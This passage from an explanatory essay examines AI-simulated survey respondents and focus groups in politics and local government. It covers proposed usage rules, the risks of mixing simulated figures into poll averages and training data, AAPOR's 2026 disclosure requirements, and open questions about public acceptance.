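*Using AI for Political Polling*, another publication from Harvard's Ash Center, points out that officials could also ask simulated residents follow-up questions immediately. But Rothschild and colleagues suspect that models are least accurate for the groups that cost the most to reach, which are the groups officials would most want to simulate. They think it would be safer to use simulations to decide which groups need extra recruitment for the human sample.

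Whether residents gain or lose depends on whether the simulation replaces a real consultation. Suppose a council makes 100 decisions a year and consults on ten of them. If it simulates opinion on the other 90, residents lose nothing and the council may notice something it would have missed. If it also cancels the ten consultations, residents lose their only direct say. A sensible rule would let officials use a simulation as a reason to hold a consultation but never to cancel one.

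Such a rule will be hard to keep because simulation is cheaper and faster. Novelli and colleagues expect busy party strategists to choose the faster method and, over several campaigns, to lose the ability to interpret real conversations, for example to tell polite agreement from enthusiasm. They accept that a party with no tradition of such research might still gain from cheap simulation.

### Conditions for simulated focus groups

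*Fake Plastic Voters* sets out in full the rules for political parties that Novelli outlined to Karpas. Novelli and colleagues rule out using simulated groups to learn how voters make sense of politics, even when the stakes are low. If a party wants to use them to compare messages or test a strategy, the requirements rise with the harm that a wrong answer could do.

| Use of the result | What the party needs |
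|---|---|
| Internal learning | A model playing invented voters, or simulated voters based on real data |
| Limited and fairly reversible choices, such as allocating staff | Simulated voters based on real data, with corrections from people |
| Paid advertising or targeting voters | A simulation corrected by people, plus live groups or experiments before the party acts |

In an invented example, a party tests three messages. Message A does best with simulated voters, but real swing voters respond most strongly to message B and raise doubts about A that the simulated voters did not. The example illustrates the procedure but isn't evidence that it works.

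Many of these rules respond to faults in current models, such as excessive agreeableness and the loss of minority views. If simulations became accurate, parties would have less reason to check them against human groups. But they would have more reason to follow the paper's bans on using simulated voters to design attacks aimed at a rival's supporters, discourage groups from voting or refine disinformation, because accuracy would make these tactics more effective. Novelli and colleagues admit that the bans are not self-enforcing. They also say parties should never present simulated findings to outsiders as public opinion.

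### Simulated figures among real polls

Simulated results can affect people who never use them. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) explains why the site, which combines polls into averages, leaves out AI-generated ones. If nine real polls put support for a policy at 44% and three simulations put it at 50%, including the simulations would raise the average to 45.5%, although no real person had changed their mind. A firm that then checked its own simulation against this average would be comparing it partly with other simulations.

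The same thing could happen in training. If a news article reports a simulated percentage as what "people" think, as Axios did with Aaru's figures, a later model may learn it alongside genuine polls. Its answers could then agree with the earlier simulation just because its training text included the result.

Published figures may also change opinion. Weatherby and Recht, quoted in Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*, warn that simulated polls can "influence public opinion itself" rather than just report it. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas she fears that politicians will use AI to learn what the public thinks and then reflect it back to the public. Real polls can influence people too, but the next poll can record any resulting change in opinion.

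AI-generated answers and fake participants also threaten real surveys, but *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) reports that Pew's researchers still consider rigorous methods reliable.

### Disclosure rules in 2026

Besides regulating word choice, AAPOR's amended code requires members who publish AI-generated responses to describe how they produced them and give the number of human responses. Members must also state which tasks AI performed and how researchers checked the output, or say that they don't know. If a client publicly misrepresents a member's data, the member must try in good faith to correct the record in a similar forum.

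The rules are less clear about mixed studies. Under the code, "poll" implies mainly human respondents, and AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) says the term should not describe AI-generated data "alone". A firm that added AI agents to a larger human sample, as the Public Sentiment Institute did, could therefore argue that it had conducted a poll, provided it disclosed the agents. Rothschild and colleagues also avoid the term "synthetic samples" and prefer "synthetic responses", because nobody has drawn a sample.

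Full disclosure is also difficult for researchers who build digital twins. AAPOR expects members to share their data on request after removing anything that could identify participants, and its summary warns that AI makes people easier to identify. A two-hour interview about someone's life would be hard to make anonymous without removing the details that made the twin useful.

At the Insights Association, Melanie Courtright, in *Code in Action*, writes that researchers should adopt synthetic data deliberately and transparently.

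### Whether people accept the decision

Disclosure gives people a chance to reject a decision because of how officials reached it. The evidence on whether they would is indirect. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments endorsed many statements that they knew an algorithm had written, but those statements were based on opinions the participants had supplied. In another study, people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. Novelli and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people find emotionally important messages less authentic when they believe AI wrote them.

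Researchers could test this by describing the same decision, such as moving a clinic, to several randomly chosen groups. One group would read that the council had consulted residents, another that it had used a simulation, and a third that it had done neither. A fourth could read that the simulation had matched a survey of residents exactly, which would separate doubts about accuracy from objections to not being asked. The most informative answers would come from people who disliked the decision, since those who liked it might accept it anyway. If opponents accepted the decision less readily after a simulation than after no consultation, officials would have a strong incentive to hide the simulation.
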